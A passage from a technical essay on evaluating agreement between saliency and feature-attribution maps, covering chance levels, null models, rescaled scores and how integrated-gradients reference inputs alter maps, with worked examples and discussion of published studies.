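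If $\mu$ is the mean of the scores and $\sigma$ their standard deviation, the same ratio equals $1/(1+\sigma^2/\mu^2)$, so the chance level is higher for flatter maps, where $\sigma$ is small relative to $\mu$. Min-max scaling can make a signed map very flat. In a Gaussian map of 50,000 pixels, the extremes lie a little over four standard deviations from the mean, so most scores are close to 0.5 after scaling. Two unrelated maps scaled this way have a cosine of about 0.95.

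Scores for individual pairs of unrelated maps vary around the expected value. For signed Gaussian scores, the standard deviation of the cosine is about $1/\sqrt d$, which is 0.036 for a 784-pixel digit and 0.35 for a table with eight columns. Rank correlations also have an expected value of 0 for unrelated maps and a spread that shrinks as $d$ grows. The spread is large with only three features. The loan applicant's two IG maps had a Spearman correlation of 0.5 when ranked by signed score, but half of all random orderings of three features would score at least that high.

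*Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) reports the Kendall correlation between gradients and attention weights (the weights a text model gives to the words it reads). For negative film reviews, the average was 0.40 in a set of single sentences and 0.37 in a set of full reviews. Yet the correlation was statistically significant for only 59% of the sentences, which average 19 words, and for practically all of the reviews, which average 179. Jain and Wallace point out that significance here depends largely on the length of the text. A significant correlation is one that unrelated rankings would be unlikely to produce, but it can still be weak.

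For top-k overlap the expected value is $k/d$, because each of the $k$ features on one list has a chance of $k/d$ of being on the other. With the top three of eight features, that is 0.375. The full distribution is also easy to calculate:

$$P(j\text{ shared})=\binom{k}{j}\binom{d-k}{k-j}\Big/\binom{d}{k}.$$

Of the 56 possible second lists, 10 share no features with the first, 30 share one, 15 share two and one shares all three. More than a quarter of unrelated pairs therefore agree on at least two of their top three features, an overlap that would look respectable in a report.

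These formulas assume that every feature has the same chance of a high score. IG with a black reference image breaks that assumption because it gives every black pixel a score of zero. The earlier digit has 627 black pixels out of 784. If two maps of it have unrelated scores on the other 157 pixels, each the absolute value of a Gaussian draw, their cosine is still about 0.64. Their Pearson correlation is about 0.58, even though it subtracts the mean, because both maps are zero in the same places. If the zeros fell in unrelated places, as they roughly would for maps of two different pictures, the cosine would be only about 0.13 and the Pearson correlation about 0.

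### Blur and coarse grids

Neighbouring pixels in a real map tend to have similar scores, and blurring makes them more similar still. A map with 50,176 pixels (224 by 224) then has far fewer independent values than pixels. If we blur two maps of random signed noise with a Gaussian kernel whose standard deviation is $s$ pixels, their correlation scatters as if each map had about

$$d_{\text{eff}}\approx\frac{d}{2\pi s^2}$$

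independent values. For $s=10$ that is about 80, and the spread of the chance scores grows from 0.0045 to 0.11.

Stretching a Grad-CAM map from its 7-by-7 grid to full size has a similar effect. The stretched map still has only 49 computed values, so the standard deviation of the cosine between unrelated maps is around 0.14. A cosine of 0.3 between two signed maps is therefore about two standard deviations above chance, rather than the 67 it would be if all the pixels were independent.

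Averaging can also raise the expected score. If the tester takes absolute values before averaging over blocks, each block's average lies close to the overall mean, so the map becomes flatter. For independent Gaussian pixels, averaging over 4-by-4 blocks raises the expected cosine from 0.64 to 0.97, and averaging down to a 7-by-7 grid raises it above 0.99. Real maps flatten less because their patches are larger than a pixel, but shrinking a gradient map to compare it with Grad-CAM is still likely to produce a high chance level for cosine. Pearson correlation avoids this problem, though its scores still vary widely when each map has only 49 values.

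Smoothness leaves the expected top-k overlap at $k/d$ as long as the highlighted patches can fall anywhere, but individual scores become more extreme because two patches either miss each other or share many pixels. The expected overlap also rises if both maps tend to highlight the same region. For example, two lists of 100 pixels chosen at random from a whole digit image share 13% of their pixels on average, but this rises to 51% if both lists are drawn only from the central 196 pixels.

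### Measuring the level through the same pipeline

To measure the chance level, the tester replaces one map of each pair with an unrelated map and repeats every later step exactly, including the treatment of signs, rescaling, resizing and tie-breaking. The average of many such scores is the chance level, and their spread shows how high an unrelated pair can score by luck. This also works for measures with no convenient formula. *Explanation Bias is a Product* (2025), a study of whether explanation methods prefer certain words or positions, imitates ten training seeds with ten fully random models, each of which repeatedly picks the top word at random from 20 positions. The real explanations had low consistency between seeds, but they were still much more consistent than the random models.

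What counts as unrelated depends on the question.

| Replacement map | What it preserves | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Random values, or the real map with its pixels shuffled | At most the values | Do the maps match at all? |
| The real map, shifted with wrap-around | Values and patch sizes | Do the patches coincide more often than patches of this size would anyway? |
| The method's map of another image | The method's usual texture and its preferred regions | Is the agreement specific to this image? |
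| A smooth blob in the centre | Only a preference for the middle | Would pointing at the middle do as well? |

Two pairs of maps scored with the same measure can have different chance levels. The earlier test maps $a=(10,3,2,1,0)$ and $b=(10,1,2,3,0)$ had a cosine of 0.965, while $a$ and $c=(4,3.9,3.8,3.7,0)$ had 0.77. Shuffling the second map into every possible order gives an average cosine of 0.45 for the first pair and 0.60 for the second, which is higher because $c$ is flatter than $b$. So the second pair is closer to chance than its raw score suggests.

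In medical imaging, researchers usually calculate the chance level instead of measuring it. Han and Kim (2026), in *Ablation-Corrected Evaluation of Attribution Maps in Echocardiographic Ejection-Fraction Models*, studied networks that use ultrasound video of the heart to estimate the ejection fraction, the share of its blood that the left ventricle pumps out with each beat. In the usual test, researchers measure the fraction of the highlighted region that lies inside an expert's tracing of the ventricle, and use the tracing's share of the image area as the chance level.

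Han and Kim measured the score that unrelated maps would get. They placed both the saliency maps and the ventricle tracings on a 7-by-7 grid, counted a cell as ventricle if the tracing covered more than 20% of it, and thresholded each map at its 70th percentile. Random maps that went through the same steps had an average overlap of 0.164 for adults and 0.124 for children, whose ventricles fill less of the grid. Comparing raw overlaps between the two groups would therefore mix differences in anatomy with differences in the maps.

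They attribute the gap between measured chance and the area ratio to the spatial structure of the maps, but the grid seems a simpler explanation. If every cell is equally likely to be highlighted, the expected overlap is the share of cells that count as ventricle. The two measured values correspond to about eight and six cells out of 49. The 20% rule makes that share larger than the tracing's share of the image area. Random cells are also an easy baseline to beat. All the adult films show the heart in the same standard view, so a map from another patient would probably overlap the ventricle at a much higher rate than 0.164.

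The corrected score also leaves out whether the network uses the ventricle. A transformer reached 3.55 times chance and a convolutional network 4.20 times, a gap of 18%. Han and Kim then replaced the ventricle with pixels sampled from elsewhere in the ultrasound picture. The convolutional network's prediction moved six times as much as when they replaced an equally large control region, and the transformer's moved only twice as much. For 62% of the transformer's cases, neither the ventricle nor the region highlighted by the map made a difference. (The transformer's raw overlaps in three training runs average 0.50, which is 3.0 times 0.164, not 3.55, so the published multiples can't be turned back into overlaps with this one chance value.)

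### What eye-tracking research found earlier

Vision researchers had worked on the same problem for years. In their field, a saliency map predicts where people will look, and researchers test it against recorded eye movements. People look at the middle of a photograph more than at its edges, partly because photographers tend to put the subject in the middle. A map that always marks the middle, whatever the photograph shows, can therefore score well.

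Bylinskii, Judd and colleagues (2016), in *What do different evaluation metrics tell us about saliency models?*, scored several such reference maps on 300 photographs, each viewed for two seconds by 39 people. For the measures that need a continuous gaze map, they made one by blurring the points where people looked.

| Prediction | Pearson | Histogram overlap | AUC | Shuffled AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
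| Uniform map | 0.00 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Gaze map of another photograph | 0.20 | 0.34 | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| Blob in the centre | 0.38 | 0.45 | 0.78 | 0.51 |
| One person's gaze on this photograph | 0.53 | 0.38 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| Estimated limit for infinitely many viewers | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.81 |

Histogram overlap scales both maps to sum to 1, then adds up the smaller of the two values at each pixel. AUC is the probability that the map gives a higher value to a point where someone looked than to another point chosen at random. Shuffled AUC takes the other points from places where people looked in different photographs.

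The central blob scores 0.78 on AUC, almost as high as the 0.80 for the gaze of one person who looked at the photograph. On shuffled AUC, the blob scores only at chance, because the comparison points also cluster in the middle. The blob scores higher than the person on histogram overlap, since one person's gaze is sparse and misses many places that others looked at. A tester who knew only that a uniform map scores 0.50 on AUC would overestimate how much information about the photograph a map scoring 0.78 contains.

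Bylinskii and colleagues note that shuffled AUC, in removing the effect of the centre, penalises a map for correctly predicting that people look at the middle. *Saliency Benchmarking Made Easy* (Kümmerer, Wallis and Bethge, 2017) shows that if the probability of a look at each point is known, the best map for ordinary AUC is that probability, and the best map for shuffled AUC is that probability divided by the usual preference for the centre at that point. No single map can therefore be the best on every measure, even with perfect knowledge of where people look.

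A third measure, information gain, takes the average log-probability that a map assigns to the points where people looked and subtracts the same quantity for a baseline, such as the central blob. The subtracted term doesn't depend on the map being tested, so changing the baseline shifts all scores on an image equally and keeps their order the same. Likewise, subtracting a common chance level from agreement scores doesn't change which pair of maps ranks first. A measure with the correction built in, such as shuffled AUC, can change the order.

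### Repeat runs and the rescaled score

The upper end of the scale also needs a reference. Two maps computed in the same way may differ because the saliency method or the model's training involves randomness. The agreement between such repeats is the ceiling, and no comparison should be expected to exceed it. The repeats should vary whatever random choices differ between the maps under test and keep everything else fixed.

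*A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification* (2026) shows how far below 1 the ceiling on agreement can lie. Across 20 training seeds (190 pairs), the Spearman correlation between SHAP rankings of 47 features averaged 0.917 for a linear model but 0.76 to 0.79 for two tree ensembles. Many features had scores close to zero in the tree models, and their order changed from run to run. For the top five features, the tree ensembles had Jaccard indices of 0.80 and 0.76, while a small neural network had 0.38. So a Spearman correlation of 0.75 that involves one of the tree ensembles may be about as high as the noise allows, and a ceiling measured with one score or model can't be reused for another.

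For eye movements, Bylinskii and colleagues estimated the ceiling by using the eye movements of one group of viewers to predict those of another, with groups of 1 to 19 people, and extrapolating to infinitely many. The sizes of the regions being compared can also limit the score. In the heart study, the highlighted region consists of the cells above the 70th percentile, about 15 of the 49. If the ventricle fills eight cells, even a perfect map has only 8/15, or 0.53, of its highlighted region inside the tracing.

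With a score $s$, a chance level $s_0$ and a ceiling $s_1$, the rescaled score is

$$s^*=\frac{s-s_0}{s_1-s_0}.$$

The corrected score is the raw score minus the chance level, divided by the ceiling minus the chance level, where the ceiling is the agreement between repeat runs. It is 0 at chance and 1 when the maps agree as well as repeat runs do. For two maps of absolute values with a cosine of 0.80, a chance level of 0.637 and a ceiling of 1, the corrected score is 0.163/0.363, or about 0.45. If repeat runs only reach 0.90, the corrected score is about 0.62. Han and Kim cite a precedent from 1985, the adjusted Rand index, which applies this kind of correction when comparing two groupings.

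Bylinskii and colleagues used the same idea to compare measures. When they deleted three quarters of the salient pixels from a gaze map, the AUC fell from its limit of 0.92 to 0.67. That drop of 0.25 is 60% of the 0.42 between the limit and chance (0.50), which leaves a rescaled score of 0.40. Deleting a quarter of the pixels lowered Pearson correlation by 15% of its range and histogram overlap by 33%. The raw scores, 0.85 and 0.78, look much closer.

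A multiple of chance can give a very different impression from a rescaled score. In *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels*, Bensmail (2025) rebuilt a published cancer classifier and refitted it on 20 resamples of the patients. Pairs of refits explained on the same 40 patients had top-50 gene lists with an average Jaccard index of 0.108, about a hundred times the 0.001 expected for random lists from the 22,835 genes. A single refit explained on two separate groups of 40 patients had an index of 0.887. With that as the ceiling, the rescaled score for agreement between refits is 0.12. Their lists overlap more than expected by chance, but most of the genes still differ.

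Rescaling cosine similarity partly repeats what Pearson correlation already does. If the chance level comes from shuffling and the ceiling is 1, the rescaled cosine equals the Pearson correlation whenever both maps have the same mean and the same Euclidean length. Maps $a$ and $b$ meet that condition, and both measures give 0.94. Maps $a$ and $c$ don't, and their rescaled cosine is 0.42 while their Pearson correlation is 0.50.

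The formula becomes unreliable when chance and ceiling are close. If they are 0.97 and 0.99, an error of 0.005 in the raw score changes the result by 0.25. If chance is above the ceiling, the denominator is negative, and maps with higher raw scores get lower rescaled scores. In the eye-tracking table, this happens for histogram overlap if the central blob is used as chance (0.45) and a single viewer as the ceiling (0.38). Reports should therefore give the raw score, chance, ceiling and the spread of the chance scores alongside the rescaled score.

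### When ordinary retraining changes the map

Attention weights are positive and sum to 1 over the words of a text, so people often read them as a saliency map. To test this reading, Jain and Wallace kept the rest of the trained network fixed and searched, for each text, for weights as different as possible from the original ones that changed the predicted probability by at most 0.01. They measured the difference by the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical weights and at most 0.69. For many texts, the divergence came close to the maximum. In one negative film review, the original weights highlighted "waste" and the alternative weights highlighted "was", but the model predicted a negative review with equal confidence. Jain and Wallace concluded that attention weights don't provide a meaningful explanation.

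A divergence near 0.69 sounds extreme, but Jain and Wallace had not measured how much the weights vary when nobody tampers with them. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, measured this by training eight models that differed only in their random seed. On a set of short film-review sentences, the weights hardly changed between seeds, so the alternatives found by the search were unusual. On hospital discharge summaries of patients without diabetes, the weights varied widely between seeds, which they argue makes the large divergences on those texts less impressive.

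Differences between training seeds lowered the ceiling for the rescaled score. If the saliency maps from two ordinary training runs disagree on a text, a third set of weights may also produce a map that disagrees with both, so that disagreement is weak evidence of tampering.

Jain and Wallace could accept the measurement and still keep their conclusion, because weights that change with the seed are hardly a dependable explanation either. They had suggested that the two groups of patients differ because a few words indicate diabetes, and when those words are absent, no particular word is responsible for the prediction. The seed comparison doesn't settle whether attention explains a prediction, but it does show which large differences need an explanation beyond ordinary variation.

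Wiegreffe and Pinter also trained complete models to copy the original predictions while moving their attention away from the original weights. On all four datasets, they found models that classified about as well as the original but whose attention diverged from it by an average of 0.41 to 0.51, compared with 0.04 to 0.10 for models trained only to copy the predictions. They accept that such alternatives exist, but conclude that searching separately for each text had made them seem much easier to find than they are.

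### The objection that every null model assumes something

A null model is the rule that generates the unrelated maps, and a tester can choose one that makes the result look good. Almost any two smooth maps of the same photograph will agree more than two maps of independent random pixels. Critics can object that a chance level calculated this way is as arbitrary as the raw score it was meant to correct.

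In the gene study, a cosine of 0.55 would be overwhelming evidence of agreement if the baseline were random vectors, but it is unremarkable compared with models trained on shuffled labels. For independent signed scores, the expected cosine is 0, and hardly any pair of maps with hundreds of genes would exceed 0.5. Bensmail instead shuffled the labels, so that the models had no real difference between tumour and normal tissue to learn, and then trained and explained them as before. In two versions of this control, 51% and 67% of pairs had a cosine above 0.5, compared with every pair of the real models. Models trained on the same shuffled labels can pick up the same accidental patterns, which random vectors don't contain.

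A stricter null model isn't always better. Using maps of other images as the baseline discounts agreement that comes from both maps highlighting the centre, but that agreement is correct if the objects are in the centre and the classifier uses them. The problem is worse if the other image shows the same thing. Two handwritten sevens may have similar maps because the network uses the same stroke in both, and treating that similarity as chance would hide a correct result. Using maps from a network with random weights instead tests whether the method depends on the trained model at all.

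Leaving out the null model still leaves an assumption about chance, because a reader who sees 0.80 on a scale that ends at 1 will assume that unrelated maps would score 0. For maps of absolute values, that is almost certainly wrong. Hwang and colleagues calibrate SHAP disagreement with two null models, a Dirichlet distribution for score sizes and a Mallows model for rankings, and call them yardsticks rather than ground truth. It seems right to treat all null models this way.

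The null model should keep everything that the two maps would share even if the claim under test were false. To support the claim that two methods highlight the same part of a particular photograph, their score should be compared with scores from maps of other photographs, and preferably from a central blob as well. For the weaker claim that the maps aren't random, shuffling a map's pixels is enough if the map has no smooth patches, and shifting the whole map is enough if it does. If the score is higher than those from the random maps but not those from maps of other images, the methods share a general tendency, such as favouring edges or the centre, and the test has found no agreement specific to the image.

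## How the reference input changes agreement

One model and one picture can give two integrated-gradients (IG) maps with a cosine of 0.55 or −0.40, depending only on which plain images serve as references. The reference input also changes the score between maps of two different pictures, and with it the chance level. Both effects appear in a model that simply adds up its inputs:

$$f(x)=\sum_i x_i .$$

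Every slope of this model is 1, so the IG score of a feature is $x_i-x_i'$, the input minus the reference.

### One picture, three references

Take a picture of three pixels with brightness 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, where 0 is black and 1 is white.

| Reference | IG map | Cosine with the first map | Cosine after absolute values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | (0.1, 0.5, 0.9) | 1 | 1 |
| Mid-grey | (−0.4, 0, 0.4) | 0.55 | 0.68 |
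| White | (−0.9, −0.5, −0.1) | −0.40 | 0.40 |

All three maps are exact. The brightest pixel matters most with a black reference, and the darkest with a white one. Taking absolute values changes the cosine between those two maps from −0.40 to 0.40. This does not indicate weak agreement, because shuffling one of the maps gives an average cosine of 0.70, and 0.40 is the lowest that any ordering of its three values could give.

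Pearson correlation solves the problem only when all pixels have the same weight. The signed black and white maps differ by exactly 1 at every pixel, so their correlation is 1. If the model subtracts the middle pixel instead of adding it, the maps become (0.1, −0.5, 0.9) and (−0.9, 0.5, −0.1), and their correlation is −0.35.

If an image contains only pure black and pure white pixels, the maps from a black reference and a white reference have a cosine of exactly 0 for any model. Each reference gives a score of zero to the pixels that match it, so no pixel has a non-zero score in both maps. Their top-$k$ lists also share no pixels, provided each map has at least $k$ non-zero scores. Scanned handwritten digits come close to this case.

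### Two pictures, one reference

Now take two inputs with opposite orders, (1, 2) and (2, 1), and compute both maps from the same reference.

| Reference | Map of (1, 2) | Map of (2, 1) | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1.5, 1.5) | (−0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, −0.5) | −1 |
| (0, 0) | (1, 2) | (2, 1) | 0.8 |
| (−10, −10) | (11, 12) | (12, 11) | 0.996 |

The model and the inputs stay the same throughout. If $\bar x$ is the average of the two inputs, each map splits into two parts:

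$$x-x'=(x-\bar x)+(\bar x-x').$$

The first part distinguishes the two inputs. The second part is the same in both maps, and it grows as the reference moves away. For a reference $(c,c)$ at a distance of $m=1.5-c$ from the average on each feature, the cosine is

$$\frac{m^2-0.25}{m^2+0.25},$$

which starts at −1 and approaches 1. A distant reference therefore makes any two maps look alike. The input (3, 0) has little in common with (1, 2), but with the reference (−10, −10) their maps have a cosine of 0.985. The 0.996 is hardly above that, so a tester who changes the reference has to measure the chance level again.

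Sundararajan and colleagues' advice to choose a reference with an output near zero doesn't prevent this. The reference (−10, 10) has an output of exactly 0, and it gives the maps (11, −8) and (12, −9), whose cosine is 0.9999. Pearson correlation removes the shared part only if that part is the same size on every feature. With the reference (−10, 0), the maps are (11, 2) and (12, 1), and their Pearson correlation goes from −1 to 1. (Two features allow no values in between.)

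### Why a black reference hides dark pixels

IG gives a score of zero to any feature that equals its reference value, however steeply the model's output changes with that feature. This happens with the black background of a handwritten digit. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* shows that, with a black reference, the black parts of a killer whale in a photograph get no importance. A reference of any other colour does the same to the parts of an image in that colour. In tabular data, an all-zero reference would give no importance to a blood sugar level of 0, although that level would kill the patient.

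Sundararajan and colleagues knew about this and considered it part of a reference's purpose, since a map shouldn't highlight missing features. But black can also be information. The 2020 article includes a network trained to recognise handwritten digits from images in which the brightness of the top left corner encodes the answer, as 255 × digit/9. The network was over 99% accurate, and removing the corner patch confirmed that it relied on the patch. The patch is black for a zero, so IG with a black reference would give it a score of exactly zero. A white reference would do the same for a nine. Maps made using expected gradients over the training images did show the patch.

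The same example shows the risk of choosing a reference by how its map looks. The smoothed output of an edge detector traced the digit and looked more sensible than the map that highlighted the corner, but it had nothing to do with how the network worked.

The article goes through several alternatives to a single colour, and each has its own fault.

| Reference | How to make it | Fault |
|---|---|---|
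| One colour | Fill the image | Hides pixels of that colour |
| Maximum distance | Move each pixel to the farther end of its range | Contains a rough negative of the picture, so it doesn't represent missing information |
| Blurred copy | Average each pixel with its neighbours | Favours edges and fine texture, because smooth areas barely change |
| Uniform noise | Draw each pixel at random from the whole range | Hides pixels that happen to land near their own value |
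| Gaussian noise | Add random noise to the picture itself | Hides pixels in the same way, and needs a choice of noise level |
| Training images | Average the maps over many of them | Takes more samples to settle |

A single random noise image is an especially poor baseline. For about one pixel in ten, the noise value falls within 0.05 of the pixel's own brightness, so the pixel's score is close to zero. A second noise image does this to a different set of pixels. In the adding model, if a picture's pixels are spread evenly between black and white, two maps of it made with independent noise images have an expected cosine of only about 0.5. This would look like serious instability, even though the model, input and method are the same.

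The article tested its references on 1,000 images by deleting the highest-scored pixels. Training images and uniform noise did better than most of the other references, but the article doesn't name a best one, partly because the blurred reference did well when the test deleted pixels by blurring them.

### Shifting the input without changing the model

Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2019) tested the role of the reference in *The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods*. They took a digit classifier and made a second one that expects every pixel value to be lower by a constant. The second network's first-layer biases are changed to cancel the shift, so both networks have the same output and gradients for the same picture. They argue that a reliable method should also give the same map for both.

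The plain gradient passes the test, but gradient times input fails because the input values have changed while the gradients haven't. Integrated gradients (IG) passed with a black image as its reference and failed with an all-zero one.

In the adding model, for example, subtracting 1 from every pixel changes the input (0.1, 0.5, 0.9) to (−0.9, −0.5, −0.1), and the second model adds 3 to its sum to keep the output the same. With zero as the reference, IG returns (−0.9, −0.5, −0.1) for the second model, the same map that a white reference gave before. Zero means black in the first coding and white in the second, so the test compares two different references.

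The obvious reply is that the reference should shift along with the input. If the second network is $f_2(x+s)=f(x)$ for a shift $s$, then

$$\mathrm{IG}^{f_2}(x+s,\;x'+s)=\mathrm{IG}^{f}(x,\;x'),$$

because the distances, the path and the slopes along it are all the same. I think this reply works for IG. It doesn't help gradient times input, whose reference is always zero and can't move. It also gives no reason to prefer one reference in the original coding.

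The test exposes a common gap in methods reporting: researchers often specify a "zero baseline" without describing the preprocessing. Many image pipelines subtract the average colour from every picture before passing it to the network, so an all-zero tensor represents the average colour, not black. Readers need to know the preprocessing to reproduce the map.

### How much disagreement between methods comes from the reference?

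Koenen and Wright argue most strongly that the reference matters. On the COMPAS data, which researchers use to predict reoffending, they found that different methods, as usual, ranked the features differently for the same person. But when they compared each feature's scores across people, most methods that don't rely on the plain gradient were highly correlated. They conclude that "the disagreement is mainly caused by different baselines."

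One simulated feature shows how the reference can change a ranking. It has a mean of 2 and adds its own value to the outcome. For a person whose value is 2, the feature scores about 2 against a zero reference and about 0 against the average person. Suppose another feature also adds its own value but has a mean of 0, and this person's value is 0.5. It scores about 0.5 against either reference, so it ranks below the first feature with the zero reference and above it with the average person.

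In their main simulations, Koenen and Wright trained networks on data with 12 features whose true effects they knew, and repeated this 200 times. For each feature, they computed the Pearson correlation between the known effects and each method's scores over 1,000 test cases. IG and similar methods did well with the feature means as the reference, as did methods that average over many references. Methods with a fixed zero reference did worse on non-linear effects, particularly when the features weren't centred on zero. After centring, most methods agreed, except for plain gradients and one method that weights positive and negative contributions differently.

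The results support a narrower claim than the quoted one. In the simulated data the effects simply add up, $f(x)=\sum_j h_j(x_j)$, and for a model like that

$$\mathrm{IG}_j(x,x')=h_j(x_j)-h_j(x_j').$$

Changing the reference shifts a feature's score by the same amount for every person. This doesn't affect Pearson correlation across people, but it can completely change how features rank within one person's map. The simulations therefore show that different references alone can produce the kind of disagreement seen in practice. They compare maps with known effects rather than with each other, so they don't measure how much of the disagreement would disappear if all methods used the same reference.

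Real models also have interactions between features. In the loan model, the effect of a higher income depends on the years in the job, so changing the reference changes the slopes as well as the offsets. Koenen and Wright left out interactions and correlated features and used only fully connected networks. The plain gradient has no reference, so its disagreement with the other methods must have another cause.

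In their last simulation, half of the 20 features had no effect, and the test was whether the 10 features with the largest absolute scores were the ones that did. Methods that used the feature means as a single reference did clearly worse than methods that average over many references, although the two groups had performed almost identically before. A single mean reference gives an important feature a low score whenever its value is near average, for the same reason that a black reference hides the whale.

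### References for tables

In *On Baselines for Local Feature Attributions*, Haug, Zürn and colleagues (2021) tried six kinds of reference on five tabular datasets, including credit card fraud, spam and COMPAS. They used four methods: IG, DeepLIFT (which passes differences from a reference back through the network layer by layer) and two versions of SHAP. They judged each reference by replacing the highest-scored features with random noise and measuring the drop in the model's F1 score, a measure of accuracy suited to unequal class sizes.

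Maximum-distance and uniform references often did no better than a random choice of features, although uniform noise did well in the image results. Haug and colleagues suggest that uniform draws produce rows unlike any in the data, for example with a combination of values that no customer has. A constant, Gaussian noise, a blurred row and a sample of training rows were all competitive, and none was consistently best.

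Some of these references mean something different for tabular data. Haug and colleagues standardised the continuous columns, so their constant zero was each column's average, which is a much more sensible reference than an income of zero dollars. They also blurred each row under 1,000 random column orders and averaged the results, because columns have no natural neighbours to blur with. This averaging brings the blurred row close to a constant, so it is unsurprising that the blurred and zero references performed almost identically.

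The test measured how well each reference's maps predict the effect of adding noise, so references with similar results may still produce different maps. For example, if two columns carry similar information, one reference could favour the first and another the second, and removing either might cause the same drop in F1.

### Twelve references on two image networks

Myana, Jha and Wu (2026), in *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*, compared twelve references on two image classifiers, the convolutional ResNet101 and the transformer EVA-02. They didn't use plain IG. Their variant, ERIG, takes each small change in the output along the path and divides it among the pixels:

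$$\mathrm{ERIG}_i=\int \frac{\exp(g_i^2/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(g_j^2/\tau)}\,df .$$

Here $g_i$ is the slope for pixel $i$ at that point of the path, and $\tau$ controls how evenly the shares are spread. The shares always sum to 1.

ERIG does not multiply by $x_i-x_i'$, so a pixel that matches the reference can still receive a nonzero score. In the adding model all slopes are equal, and ERIG assigns the three pixels scores of (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) with a black reference and (−0.5, −0.5, −0.5) with a white one. After taking absolute values, the two ERIG maps are identical, while the IG maps have a cosine similarity of 0.40. IG may therefore change a lot between two plain-colour references even when ERIG barely changes.

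ERIG's maps matched the objects in the pictures about equally well whichever plain colour was used as the reference. Myana and colleagues measured the overlap between each map and a hand-drawn outline of the object, and the results for the five single-colour references stayed within 8.4% of their average. With other references, the results depended on the network, so a reference that has little effect on one network may have a large effect on another. Gaussian noise cut the overlap from 0.132 to 0.032 on EVA-02, but only from 0.162 to 0.158 on ResNet101. Uniform noise lowered it by 31% on EVA-02 but gave the best result of all twelve references on ResNet101.

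These are again scores for each reference separately. Two maps can overlap an outline equally well and highlight different halves of the object.

Myana and colleagues also tested stability by altering each image slightly 50 times and recording the largest change in the map relative to the change in the image. With a randomly chosen colour as the reference, this ratio was 1.5 on EVA-02 but 90 on ResNet101, where a white reference gave 2.6. They describe the random colour as "per-image" in their appendix but don't say whether each altered copy gets a new colour.

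If the test draws new random colours for each copy, it changes the reference and the input together. In the adding model with plain IG, random changes of up to 0.1 per pixel alter each score by a root mean square of about 0.06 if the reference stays fixed. If every copy gets a fresh noise image as its reference, the scores change by 0.41, nearly all of it due to the reference. Fresh colours might explain the jump on ResNet101, but this can't be confirmed from the published numbers. EVA-02 shows no jump, and on ResNet101 uniform and Gaussian noise were both about as stable as white. The 90 is therefore weak evidence that random colours make maps fragile.

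They also argue that their comparisons between methods hold regardless of the reference, because they used the same reference for every method compared. A common reference makes the comparison fair, but the ranking could still change with a different one, and they ran only ERIG with all twelve references.

### A case of high agreement

In an appendix to *Visual-TCAV*, De Santis, Campi and colleagues (2024) report results that seem to conflict with this. They changed the reference for IG and found rank correlations of about 0.97 to 0.99 on three image networks, and they describe their method as largely robust to reasonable choices of reference.

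De Santis and colleagues measure how much a concept, such as stripes, contributes to a prediction, such as zebra. Their method applies IG to the activations of an inner layer instead of to pixels. It keeps the positive scores, weights each channel by how closely it is associated with stripes, restricts the map to places where the network detects stripes, and sums the result into one number per image. They replaced their usual baseline of all-zero activations with either the average activations over a set of random images or random noise of a matching size, and tested five pairs of concept and class, seven layers and 200 images per pair.

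The Spearman correlation compares rankings of the images by how much stripes contributed to each, not rankings of pixels or other parts within a map.

Changing the reference can change every map without changing the order in which images are ranked. By completeness, replacing one fixed reference with another adds the same amount to every image's total score, so the rankings by total score under the two references have a Spearman correlation of exactly 1 for any model. The three-pixel picture's maps under the black and white references had a cosine of −0.40, yet both references would rank a collection of such pictures identically by total score. The concept score is a filtered and weighted sum, so this argument doesn't guarantee the same result for it, but it makes a high correlation much less surprising.

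The inner layer may also help, because many of its units output zero when they detect nothing, so all-zero activations represent absence more naturally than a black photograph does. On a scale from 0 to 1, the scores changed by 0.009 to 0.027 on average, and by up to 0.047 in the deepest layer with random noise. These results are somewhat reassuring for identifying the zebra pictures in which the stripes matter most, but not for judging whether the same pixels still rank highest.

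### Is a changed map unstable, or an answer to another question?

A defender of IG can argue that the method worked correctly in all of these examples. The loan applicant's top feature changed from income to years in the job because changing the baseline changed the question from "why 14 rather than 0?" to "why 14 rather than 9?"

The scores in an integrated gradients (IG) map sum to the difference between the model's output for the input and its output for the reference, a property called completeness. Two references with different outputs therefore require maps with different totals, so IG could not produce the same map for both without giving up completeness.

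The critic's best point is about the people who read the maps. A doctor who sees a highlighted scan wants to know why the network found a tumour, not why the scan differs from a black image rather than a white one. The programmer probably used a black reference because it was the software's default. If black and white are both acceptable ways to represent "no picture", and the choice between them moves the highlight from one region to another, the doctor's question has no stable answer, even though each map is mathematically correct.

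Neither position holds in every case. Disagreement between references could never count against a map if every change were treated as a new question. Treating every change as instability would make a sensible comparison with an average applicant count as a defect.

Low agreement between maps computed with two references is evidence of instability when the user has no reason to prefer one reference to the other. Black and mid-grey as stand-ins for an empty image, or two draws from the same noise, are interchangeable in this way for most purposes. But comparing an applicant with the average applicant is a different question from comparing them with one who barely qualified, so the two maps can reasonably differ. The tester should record which kind of comparison it is before computing the score, because afterwards it's easy to dismiss a low score as the result of asking different questions and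 to present a high score as robustness.

### Proposals for a better reference

A neutral reference is an input about which the model is undecided. Haug and colleagues describe the argument of Izzo and colleagues (2020) that a reference should lie on the decision boundary, but they didn't test the method because at the time it covered only certain networks and had no public code. With a neutral reference, the IG scores account for everything that moved the model from undecided to its answer, which is close to what people want to know about a yes-or-no decision.

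Two neutral references can still give different maps. Suppose the adding model outputs yes when the sum of the three pixels exceeds 1.2. The picture (0.1, 0.5, 0.9) has a sum 0.3 above this threshold, while the references (0.4, 0.4, 0.4) and (0, 0.2, 1) both lie exactly on it. They give the maps (−0.3, 0.1, 0.5) and (0.1, 0.3, −0.1), which have the same total but different top pixels and a cosine similarity of −0.25. Choosing between neutral references therefore requires a second rule, such as staying close to the input or to real data.

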